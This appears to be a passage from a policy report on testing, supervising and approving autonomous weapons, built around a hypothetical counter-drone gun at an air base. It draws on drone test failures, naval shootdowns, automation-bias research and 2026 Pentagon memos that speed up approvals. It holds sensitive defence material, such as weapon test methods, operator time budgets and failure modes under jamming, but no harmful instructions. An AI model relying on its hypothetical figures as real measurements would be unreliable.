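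Evidence about particular American drones is even thinner. *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*, from razomua.media, reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they often lost communications under jamming and could not strike their targets. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both sides could be right about the Altius, since a drone that fails most of the time can still hit many targets if forces launch enough of them, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the number of launches. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that Ukrainian personnel also found that the company's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

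The air-base gun does not steer by GPS, but interference could still degrade its sensors. If jamming cut the share of hostile drones that it flags from 95 to 80 per cent and raised its false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 per cent, only 35 per cent of its flags at the base would be right. The extra false alarms would cause more of that loss in accuracy than the missed drones. A trial that counted only how many drones the gun stopped under jamming would not measure those false alarms.

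### Claims about the V2U

Public evidence is weakest for weapons that are said to choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the V2U, a Russian attack drone, used AI to search for and select targets. The agency reported finding a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia processor in the drone, and said the drone could navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground.

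A drone with a powerful processor and a camera could plausibly recognize targets onboard, but it could also use those parts only to navigate, or to follow a target that a person picked before launch. Wreckage alone cannot show how the parts were used, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

Even if the V2U were proven to select targets, we would not know how well it does so. Ukraine has a reason to stress the danger and draw attention to the foreign parts, and Russia has a reason to let its enemies think the drone is sophisticated. There appears to be no independently verified count of how many V2Us found a lawful target, hit something else or crashed. Anyone who cited the drone as proof that autonomous targeting works in combat, or that such weapons are indiscriminate, would be relying only on the fact that it exists.

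### What failures in American trials show

Failures in US trials are better documented, though mostly by anonymous sources. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents with the US Navy's drone boats. In July, during a test off California, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat struck it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

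One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris defended the safety and capability of its product. The navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

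In May, more than a dozen other drone boats using Anduril's Lattice software stopped automatically off California because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside. dev.ua reports that sailors warned of a safety breach and a potential threat to life. The automatic stop may have been a fallback working as designed, but the July collision shows that stopping is not always safe, because a motionless boat is an obstacle for the boats around it. Engineers will not discover this hazard if they test the fallback on one boat by itself.

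The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) drew wider attention to several of Anduril's setbacks that November. Besides the boats, dev.ua lists a mechanical fault that damaged the engine of the Fury uncrewed fighter during ground testing, and an August test of the Anvil counter-drone system that started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that Altius drones crashed twice in tests in November, one after an 8,000-foot nosedive. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* adds that a Ghost X helicopter drone fell out of control during US Army training in Germany in January.

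Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failure is an intentional part of testing. She said the Altius had previously flown more than 2,000 hours. Chief executive Brian Schimpf told Semafor that established contractors were trying to undermine the company because it was disrupting their industry.

Prior's argument is sound but limited. A company that pushes prototypes to their limits should expect to break some, and a programme that reports no failures may have tried only easy cases. One failure proves that a particular version can fail in a particular way, but not how often, which depends on how many comparable trials went well. If the two November crashes had been the only ones in 2,000 hours, the Altius would have crashed about once every 1,000 hours. But that rate would be valid only if every hour came from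 the same version in similar conditions, and the company's total mixes tests with demonstrations and deployments. Schimpf's complaint about rivals is irrelevant to whether the drones are reliable.

The type of failure also matters. Fury's damaged engine gives no information about whether its software would recognise a target. But the Anvil fire would concern a reviewer of the air-base gun, because burning wreckage could harm people near the base even after a perfect interception. None of these reports describes a weapon attacking the wrong target, so they are weak evidence of whether that risk is high or low.

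A failed trial is useful if the team finds the cause, fixes it, and repeats both that trial and the earlier successful ones. Reviewers should worry more about a failure that the team can't explain, or that it blames on the crew without checking whether other crews would make the same mistake. Patriot's testers repeatedly attributed problems to poor training that units could correct later, but according to Hawley, the army never fixed most of those problems.

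### Seven differences for a reviewer to check

These cases suggest a list of differences between tests and combat that a reviewer can apply to a weapon's test plan. For the air-base gun, it might look like this:

| Difference | Where it appeared | How a test could represent it | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target mix | Nine enemy missiles among 41,000 coalition flights | Run recorded traffic from the base through the software and add a few drones at unannounced times | Traffic in a war that has not begun |
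| Interference | Excalibur's fall in accuracy; the false Patriot track | Jam the radar, interrogator and console link; switch on all the base's own radars together | Signals the enemy has kept secret |
| Weather and wear | The Tornado's transponder, which passed its ground check; dirt in Ukraine | Test guns that have spent months outdoors, with worn barrels and dirty lenses | Rare faults that take years to develop |
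| Crew fatigue | Patriot crews' long, quiet watches before a sudden decision | Start a raid near the end of a night shift, after several days without a target | Fear, and months of real attacks |
| Other friendly systems | Missing codes and links in Kuwait; drone boats with software from several companies | Connect the tower, the other guns and visiting aircraft, then cut one link at a time | Allies and equipment that arrive after the trial |
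| Tempo | Up to 50 tracks and about a minute to decide; equipment still in transit | Move the gun to an unfamiliar base at short notice and send twenty drones on the first night | Several real emergencies at once |
| Enemy learning | Excalibur's decline as Russia adapted | Give a red team several rounds and let it study each result | The speed and direction of a real enemy's ideas |

Testers can reproduce some of these conditions much better than others. Target mix is probably the easiest, because a base can record its own traffic for months. Wear is simple to reproduce but takes time. Crew fatigue is harder, since the crew knows that nobody will die in a trial, and a commander may be reluctant to give up a unit for two tedious weeks. Testers need separate trials to find out whether an operator can stop a bad shot in these conditions.

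Safety rules also make tests less realistic. Testers may not be able to jam satellite signals near a civil airport, and they will not let a loaded gun track a helicopter with people in it. They can instead feed artificial signals directly into the gun's receivers, but this bypasses the antenna, where some faults arise. They can also unload the gun and record whether it tries to fire, but the test then leaves out the way firing shakes the gun's camera.

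Testing the differences one at a time would miss accidents like the loss of the Tornado, which required a combination of a dead transponder, missing codes, poor communications, broad criteria and a crew trained to fire early. Testers could use combinatorial testing to cover every pair of differences, then add a few larger combinations from real accidents. For the gun, one larger combination would be a helicopter with a dead transponder returning in the rain, during a week without attacks, while the link to the control tower is down.

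Reviewers can also have the base run the gun unloaded for its first few weeks at a new site. That would measure the local mix of targets and reveal unexpected interference from the base's own equipment, but it would reveal little about how the gun behaves under attack.

Some protections require little effort. The Ministry of Defence reports that, after the Tornado was lost, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an identification signal with a control authority after take-off, because a check on the ground could not reveal a later fault. The air-base gun could do the same by interrogating each helicopter as it leaves. If the transponder did not reply, the crew could turn back, or the tower could block automatic fire until they returned. This check would not detect a transponder that failed later in the flight, so the helicopter would still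 return without identifying itself.

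## Showing that operators can supervise the weapon

When a helicopter with a dead transponder returns to the air base and the gun's software labels it a drone, the operator may be the last safeguard. The safety case assumes that the operator stops at least half of these wrong shots. The gun's exemption from senior review also depends on having an operator who can stop it. The programme office has to test whether operators notice a bad target and stop the gun in time, because putting a person at the console does not show that either condition holds.

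### What supervision requires

Richard and colleagues summarise what research on human operators has found that a supervisor needs. The supervisor must know what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where its performance breaks down, and must have the authority and the time to intervene. The stop command also has to work. For the gun, testers could look for this evidence:

| Condition | Evidence for the air-base gun |
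|---|---|
| The operator sees the right information | The console shows each track, its camera image and the tower's list of flights; when testers disable a sensor, the console reports the fault |
| The operator understands it | In trials, operators can say what the gun will fire at next and why, including when the software is wrong |
| The operator has time | Measured times from the gun's choice of target to the operator's decision, in raids of different sizes |
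| The operator has authority | Orders that let the operator stop the gun without asking; trials in which a junior operator stops it against a senior officer's wishes |
| The stop command works | Firing trials with stop commands at different moments in a burst, over a jammed link and with console faults |

All five conditions must hold at once. If each held in 90 per cent of emergencies, independently of the others, the operator could stop a bad shot in only 59 per cent of them. Raising that to 90 per cent would require each condition to hold in about 98 per cent of emergencies.

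Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not set a minimum time for the operator to decide.

### The time budget

Suppose a small drone approaches behind trees at 50 metres per second. The radar first detects it at 2 kilometres, and the gun has to stop it before it comes within 500 metres, because wreckage from a closer hit could reach parked aircraft. The drone covers the 1,500 metres between those points in 30 seconds. If ten drones arrive together and the operator handles them one at a time, the operator has an average of 3 seconds for each.

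In general, let *D* be the range at detection, *S* the range by which the gun must stop the drone, *v* the drone's speed, *m* the seconds that the equipment itself needs, and *n* the number of drones. The operator's time for each drone is:

*t* = [(*D* − *S*) ÷ *v* − *m*] ÷ *n*.

The 3-second figure doesn't include the time the equipment needs. If the radar takes 4 seconds to establish the tracks and the gun needs the last 6 seconds to aim and fire, the operator has 20 seconds to divide among the drones.

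| Drones arriving together | Seconds each, if the equipment takes no time | Seconds each, if it takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1 |

Testers can compare these times with how long operators take to check a track. Suppose console trials show that an operator needs 6 seconds to look at a track, compare it with the camera image and the tower's list, and decide. The operator can then check three drones properly. With four or more, supervision is only nominal for at least some of them, because the operator has a working stop button but no time to decide.

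The office could try to give the operator more time. A radar that detected drones at 5 kilometres would allow 80 seconds instead of 20, enough for 13 drones. But if the camera can't distinguish a helicopter from a drone at that distance in the rain, the operator will spend much of the extra time waiting for a useful image. A second operator would help if each had a separate part of the sector. The software could also refer only doubtful tracks to the operator, but that would not protect a helicopter that the software had mislabelled with high confidence.

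The operator also needs to see the gun's choice of target early enough to stop the gun from firing. If the gun fires half a second after choosing, the operator cannot prevent the first burst, however long the track has been on the screen. Engineers could make the gun wait 3 seconds before each engagement, but against ten drones the waits would use up all 30 seconds.

A single command that stops the whole gun requires the operator to make only one decision. It works well if the tower warns the operator that a helicopter is coming, but any drones in the sector may get through while the gun is stopped.

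### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data. What the captain heard from his crew was different:

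| | The ship's recordings | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles struck | Descending rapidly towards the ship |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

One operator's equipment did pick up the military code once, early in the flight. The operator had set it to interrogate the area around the airport, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. After that, much of the crew treated the track as an F-14. A sailor also checked the timetable for a civilian flight and found none. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness in the control room, the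 time difference between the two airports, and the flight's late departure.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the sailor who made them had a console that would have shown the altitude rising. Medical experts suggested that stress and fatigue had led him to reject data that didn't fit what he already believed, a pattern they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he told investigators that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable.

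The captain, William Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. The large screens he used could not show altitude in real time. He had about four minutes' notice of a possible air threat. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose not to. Once the aircraft was within about 10 miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

Senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal in the decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that unlikely, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. But Crowe recommended changes to the displays, including a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

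The Vincennes would have passed a test that only checked whether altitude appeared somewhere in the control room. The gun's testers should instead give operators a second emergency, such as a fire on the runway, and record whether they still notice that a supposed drone is moving like a helicopter.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the American ships that night, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles.

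The investigation found serious equipment faults as well as human errors. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the people on watch were unaware it was not working that night. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

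An operator who doesn't know that an identification system has failed may take the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy, rather than treating it with caution. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, but put most of the blame on the captain's decision to fire.

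The order to stop also came too late. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the staff officer on watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people either ignored or did not hear calls to stop. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in to prevent the second shot.

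U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a commander is making a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A stop procedure that works for one well-practised crew may therefore fail when the person who sees the mistake is in another unit.

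For the air-base gun, the person who notices a problem could easily be a controller in the tower. The base could give the tower its own stop button, so a controller wouldn't have to call the operator and explain the problem. Testers could then have a pilot report that the gun is tracking a helicopter, and measure how long the gun takes to stop.

In both shootdowns, the ship's captain decided to fire, so neither shows how people supervise a weapon in automatic mode. But they show that requiring a person to decide is not enough to prevent them. An operator who can only veto the gun's engagements will usually have less time than either captain had.

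The 2026 war with Iran has added little evidence on supervision so far. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service lists the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait as friendly fire. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a press report that investigators in a preliminary inquiry suspect the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. Until investigators publish what that pilot or any ground crew saw, the losses can't show how well people supervise air defences.

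### Experiments on automation bias and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

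The students had little training and nobody's life was at stake, so the 41 per cent figure does not transfer to a gun crew. The experiment still shows why testers who measure how well people spot targets unaided cannot assume that they will do as well with help from software.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore make some operators more trusting without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the study surveyed the public and did not reproduce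 the pressure or training of a military crew.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

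If that threshold applied to the gun, an operator with 20 seconds would have only 14 seconds of effective working time, enough for two 6-second checks instead of three. But the missile task allowed more time for planning than a drone raid does, and the study is almost two decades old. The study is a reason for the office to test small raids as well as large ones, but the office can't use it to set a safe number of drones.

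According to Richard and colleagues, the wider research consistently shows that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but makes people less aware of what is happening and worse at taking over when the automation fails. In studies of people supervising several vehicles or machines remotely, the time available was one of the best predictors of how well they took over, and often mattered more than experience.

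Showing operators the software's reasoning does not ensure that they can supervise the weapon. Richard and colleagues report that better displays often improve people's awareness and performance, but that some explanations lead people to rely too much on the software by making a wrong answer sound plausible. Explanations also take extra time to read. The gun's operator may find a camera image and the words "no transponder reply" more useful than a paragraph explaining why the classifier chose "drone".

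### Measuring whether the operator makes a difference

Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. A very high approval rate may mean that the software has in effect taken over the decision, or that its recommendations are good. If 999 of every 1,000 proposed shots are correct, an excellent operator will approve about 99.9 per cent of them, which is almost the same rate as someone who approves everything without looking.

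Testers can check whether operators stop wrong shots by deliberately including wrong targets in the trial. The safety case depends on operators stopping at least half of the wrong automatic shots. An operator who stops half on average would stop 15 or more out of 20 only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score of 15 would support the claim with more than 95 per cent confidence, provided the trials were independent. A score of 14 would fall just short. Twenty trials with one unusually alert operator would show little about the rest of the crew, so the office should spread the trials across operators and shifts.

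When the rain rule requires approval for every shot, the safety case needs a much lower error rate. If it assumes that operators approve fewer than one in 100 proposed shots at helicopters, testers need 299 trials of such shots without a mistaken approval. Recorded tracks and a simulated console would make this affordable, though testers should also run a few live trials to check that operators behave the same way when real aircraft are flying.

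Mistakes in a trial also have to be rare enough to surprise the operator. If every tenth target is a helicopter, operators will learn to expect one. Testers could add one silent helicopter, at an unannounced time, to the long, quiet watches they use to test crew fatigue.

The test result should limit how the weapon is used. The office might report that operators stopped 17 of 20 wrong shots with up to three drones in view, but only 6 of 20 with ten in view. The safety case could then count the operator as a safeguard only for raids of up to three drones. For larger raids, the office would have to rely on something else, such as blocking automatic fire whenever a helicopter is flying.

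### Standards of human control

Governments and campaigners use different standards for how much human involvement a weapon needs. The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" in American policy can mean broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, and do not require manual control of it. Exercising judgement before switching on automatic mode might therefore satisfy the policy, even if nobody can assess each of ten drones.

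Many campaigners and some governments want "meaningful human control". Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase in 2013, proposed that people should have adequate information about the targets and their surroundings, take a positive action to start an attack, and be accountable for it. How strict this is depends largely on what counts as an attack. If switching on an anti-drone gun for the night starts one long attack, a single action in the evening might be enough. If firing at each drone is a separate attack, an operator who can only veto shots does not start the attack.

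The American wording gives a programme office little idea of what evidence would be inadequate. The campaigners' wording names some necessary conditions but leaves people to decide how much information or time an operator needs for control to be meaningful. Neither standard can replace measurements of what operators do, though measurements cannot settle the dispute, because people can agree that an operator had 2 seconds for each drone and disagree about whether that is acceptable.

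The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026, which the Pentagon did not release to the public, could make human monitoring more common. According to NDTV, it envisages a move from current systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also predicts that AI will speed up operations and shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which would leave a monitor less time to intervene.

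The revised text does warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The chapter on AI is about the future of targeting, so it does not show that any current weapon works this way. If forces adopt the approach, each programme will have to show that its human monitors can keep up.

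### Whether software would do better than a stressed crew

Ronald Arkin, who developed the ethical governor, has argued that robots could avoid some human errors in war because they do not feel fear or reject facts that contradict their expectations. He cites the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting such facts. Software that compared successive altitude readings would not have reported a climbing airliner as descending. On this view, giving a frightened or exhausted person the final say could make a weapon more dangerous.

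The argument is strong for simple measurements, but altitude was only part of the decision. Crowe noted that the navy had never claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. A program that correctly registered the airliner's climb would still have had to interpret a stray military code, unanswered warnings and a course towards the ship. If its rules had treated those signs as hostile, it might have fired too.

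The Gettysburg is a harder case for Arkin's argument because the ship's equipment was faulty. An automatic system that received no friendly identification and did not detect the fault could have made the same mistake faster. Software can also repeat an error across a fleet. A navy officer told reporters that the interoperability problem with the Gettysburg's identification system also affected other types of ship.

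Even if software is more accurate than a crew, a person may be a useful check on it. Suppose the gun's software, working alone, would fire at 20 of 1,000 silent helicopters, and a crew without the software would fire at 50. If a crew supervising the software stops half of its bad shots, the gun fires at only 10. But the crew may also stop good shots and let drones through, so testers need to count both the bad shots and the good shots it stops. They could play the same recorded tracks, with the same sensor faults, to the software alone, the crew alone and the crew supervising the software.

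Software can also check the crew's work. If an operator labels a track as a diving drone while the radar shows it climbing, the console could display the contradiction and require the operator to look again before approving a shot. That check would take a second or two, which the crew can spare when one drone is approaching but not when ten arrive together.

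## Approving the weapon for use and re-approving it after changes

After the operator trials, an official in the military department that bought the gun decides whether to field it, because the gun is exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### What the approving official receives

The official gets the documented reason for the exemption, the legal opinion and its conditions, the safety case with signed risk acceptances, and the results of the firing, red-team and operator trials. The official weighs these against operational need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues note that this official typically works outside the test organisation. The official should also see where the reviewers disagreed, because a summary signed by all of them tends to leave out their disagreements.

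The official also has to read the conditions together, because no single reviewer was responsible for noticing how they combine. The lawyer wants the operator to approve each shot in heavy rain, and the operator trials showed that one person can properly check about three drones in a raid. Each finding is reasonable alone, but together they mean that the gun may stop only three of ten drones that arrive in heavy rain.

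The official can refuse the gun, approve it, approve it with limits, or approve it until a certain date. The official can also combine the last two. For example, the official could allow automatic fire only while no helicopter is flying, under an approval that lapses after 90 days unless testers have finished the trials with silent helicopters.

### Weighing delay against error

Suppose drone attacks kill one person at the base every two months on average, and the gun would prevent 80 per cent of those deaths, or 0.4 a month. Nobody yet knows how often the software mistakes a helicopter that sends no transponder reply for a drone, but in the worst case it always does. With the gun as first designed, about one such helicopter returns each year, and the operator stops half of the wrong shots. If each helicopter carries five people, the gun would then kill about 0.21 people a month.

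| Decision | Deaths from drones prevented each month | Deaths from wrong shots each month, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse until the trials are finished | 0 | 0 |
| Approve without limits | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Approve, but block automatic fire while the tower has a helicopter out | 0.35 | 0.004 |

If the missing trials take three months, refusing the gun until then would result in about 1.2 deaths that it would have prevented. Approving it with the limit would prevent all but 0.15 of those deaths and remove nearly all of the risk to helicopters, so it is clearly the best choice. At a base with one-hundredth as many attacks, the limited approval would prevent 0.0035 deaths a month and might cause 0.004, so the official could reasonably wait for the trials.

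A commander can count recent attacks for this comparison, but can only guess the error rate until someone flies the trials. The table also leaves out the consequences of a mistake. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force stopped batteries from firing without its specific permission, so an error can also weaken a force's defences.

*Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, describes how US border officers at Fort Bliss, beside the Mexican border, used a Pentagon laser in February 2026 to shoot at metallic party balloons that they mistook for a drug cartel's drones. Nobody had coordinated the shooting with the FAA, the civil aviation regulator, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. People misidentified the targets in this case, but software that chooses targets could make the same mistake.

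### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes it as a way to speed up deployments at bases and other sites in the United States. Summaries by ExecutiveGov and in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement, list these main provisions:

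- Officials must use relevant approvals, test results and safety measures from other services, commands and agencies to speed up comparable decisions.
- If testing points to low or manageable risk, they must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while staff complete the longer-term documents.
- If a system has already had a safety review for a given configuration and use case, services may not conduct another one unless a material change brings a new risk.
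- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
- If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office.

The memo does not change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone weapons, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Under the memo, officials should not count buying or delivering a system as a success until trained people can use it lawfully and safely.

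In a corrected copy dated 5 November, Hegseth instructed officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". According to Vincent, the corrections remove a deputy general counsel who would have helped coordinate a fielding review, and they send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the changes.

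There is a good argument for making officials justify a refusal. Someone already has to sign for the risk of fielding a weapon, but officials who delay have rarely had to answer for the people whom drones kill in the meantime. However, the new pressure is entirely towards approval. An official who asks for more helicopter flights has to defend the request to the task force, whose job is to speed things up, whereas approving the gun meets the deadline and requires no explanation.

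Two of the provisions give a careful official some discretion. The ten days for legal review begin only when the lawyer has the necessary information, so a lawyer without data on civilian drones can say the period has not started. An interim approval depends on test results, and trials without a silent helicopter cannot show that the risk to silent helicopters is low. The official could still approve the gun on the condition that automatic fire is blocked while a helicopter is out, because the case for that limit does not depend on the missing trials.

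An interim approval for automatic fire should expire on a fixed date. The gun would then return to operator approval, which gives the people who want automatic fire a reason to finish the remaining trials. If the approval instead continues until somebody objects, a busy office may never get round to those trials, because the gun is already working and nobody is complaining.

### What the reuse of evidence assumes

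Suppose the US Navy has approved the same gun at a desert airfield, and the air force wants it for a rainy base on the coast. Under the memo, the air force has to make use of the navy's work. Some of that work transfers much better than the rest:

| Navy evidence | What must be the same at the coastal base |
|---|---|
| Drop and heat tests of the ammunition | The type of shell and how crews store it |
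| Proof that the monitor keeps the gun inside its sector | The monitor's software, and the accuracy of the radar at the new site |
| The classifier's error rates | The software version, the types of aircraft, the weather and the surroundings |
| Trials with operators | Training, console, number of operators and size of raid |
| Directions in which the gun must not fire | Nothing transfers, because the new base has a different town beside it |

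The navy's classifier made no labelling errors in 2,000 test passes by silent helicopters, which rules out an error rate above about 0.15 per cent at the desert airfield. But only 20 of those passes took place in rain, too few to rule out an error rate in rain of up to about 14 per cent. If a fifth of the flights at the coastal base pass in rain, errors in rain alone could push the overall rate there up to 2.8 per cent, above the 2 per cent that the safety case allows.

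The air force needs to fly enough passes in the rain and check that its own helicopters look like the navy's, but it does not have to repeat all 2,000 passes. The memo permits this only if the two bases have different "use cases". If officials define the use case as defending an airfield against drones, the bases match and the air force cannot repeat the safety review. It seems better to include the weather and local traffic in the definition, which would make the use cases different, because the error rate depends on both.

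Reuse also spreads mistakes. If five bases rely on one set of trials and those trials contain an error, all five have the same flaw. Hegseth made the task force a repository for technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so it could also report a near miss at one base to every other base that had borrowed the approval.

### Who checks the evidence

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check the tests that the armed services run on their own weapons. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He said an internal review had found that the office was doing redundant and non-essential work, which the law did not require and which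 slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The services have their own test agencies, and a second set of experts can delay a programme without finding anything new. But those agencies belong to the departments that want the weapons. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly. Autonomous weapons make the staff shortage worse because testers must examine classifiers, simulators and operators as well as the hardware.

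Patriot's history gives each side some support. Operational tests had found its misclassifications before the war, but nobody made the army correct them fully. A larger test office would not have helped unless it also had the authority to require those corrections.

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, relies on a different kind of check. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". MeriTalk reports that they also promised not to declare systems ready on paper, and that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

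Only combat tests a weapon against a real enemy. It exposed the Excalibur shell's weakness to jamming, and a force that cut or expanded its orders based on results at the front would have reacted sooner than one that relied on old test reports. But while combat readily reveals common failures, it is poor at revealing rare ones.

Suppose two types of gun each face 200 drones in a month. The first stops 180 and the second 170, so officials order more of the first. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight if the guns were equally good. Suppose also that the first gun mislabels one silent helicopter in 50, while the second mislabels one in 5,000. If one silent helicopter passes each gun that month, the first gun has a 98 per cent chance of identifying it correctly, which would leave no sign of the more dangerous fault in the combat record. Officials could use combat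 results to decide which gun stops more drones, but they would still need deliberate trials to learn which is safer for helicopters.

Who runs the tests also matters. According to National Law Review, the organisations to watch are the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems, for technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force for autonomous warfare, for operational testing, training and deployment. Under this arrangement, people who have to get a weapon into service quickly would also judge whether it is ready. They know how units will use the weapon, but they have an interest in finding it ready. The first version of the counter-drone memo described the task force that coordinates weapons safety reviews as part of the portfolio manager's organisation, but the corrected copy omits that description.

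Senators have proposed something similar in their version of the annual defence bill. Novelly (2026) reported in June, in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, that the bill would create a robotics command under a four-star general. Section 917 would give the command its own budget line, career fields and operational test authority. Its supporters can argue that specialists in autonomy would design better tests than officers who mostly work on ships or tanks, and would not have to wait to use another organisation's range. The objection is that the command would be testing weapons it had already decided it wanted. It could still answer to DOT&E, as the services' agencies do, but DOT&E has only 46 people and would have little time for it.

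Neither command exists yet. Only the Senate's version included Section 917, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on the final bill. The Pentagon is planning its own Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West and Strasiser plan to discuss the command's legal authorities with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. They wrote that the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not legislate.

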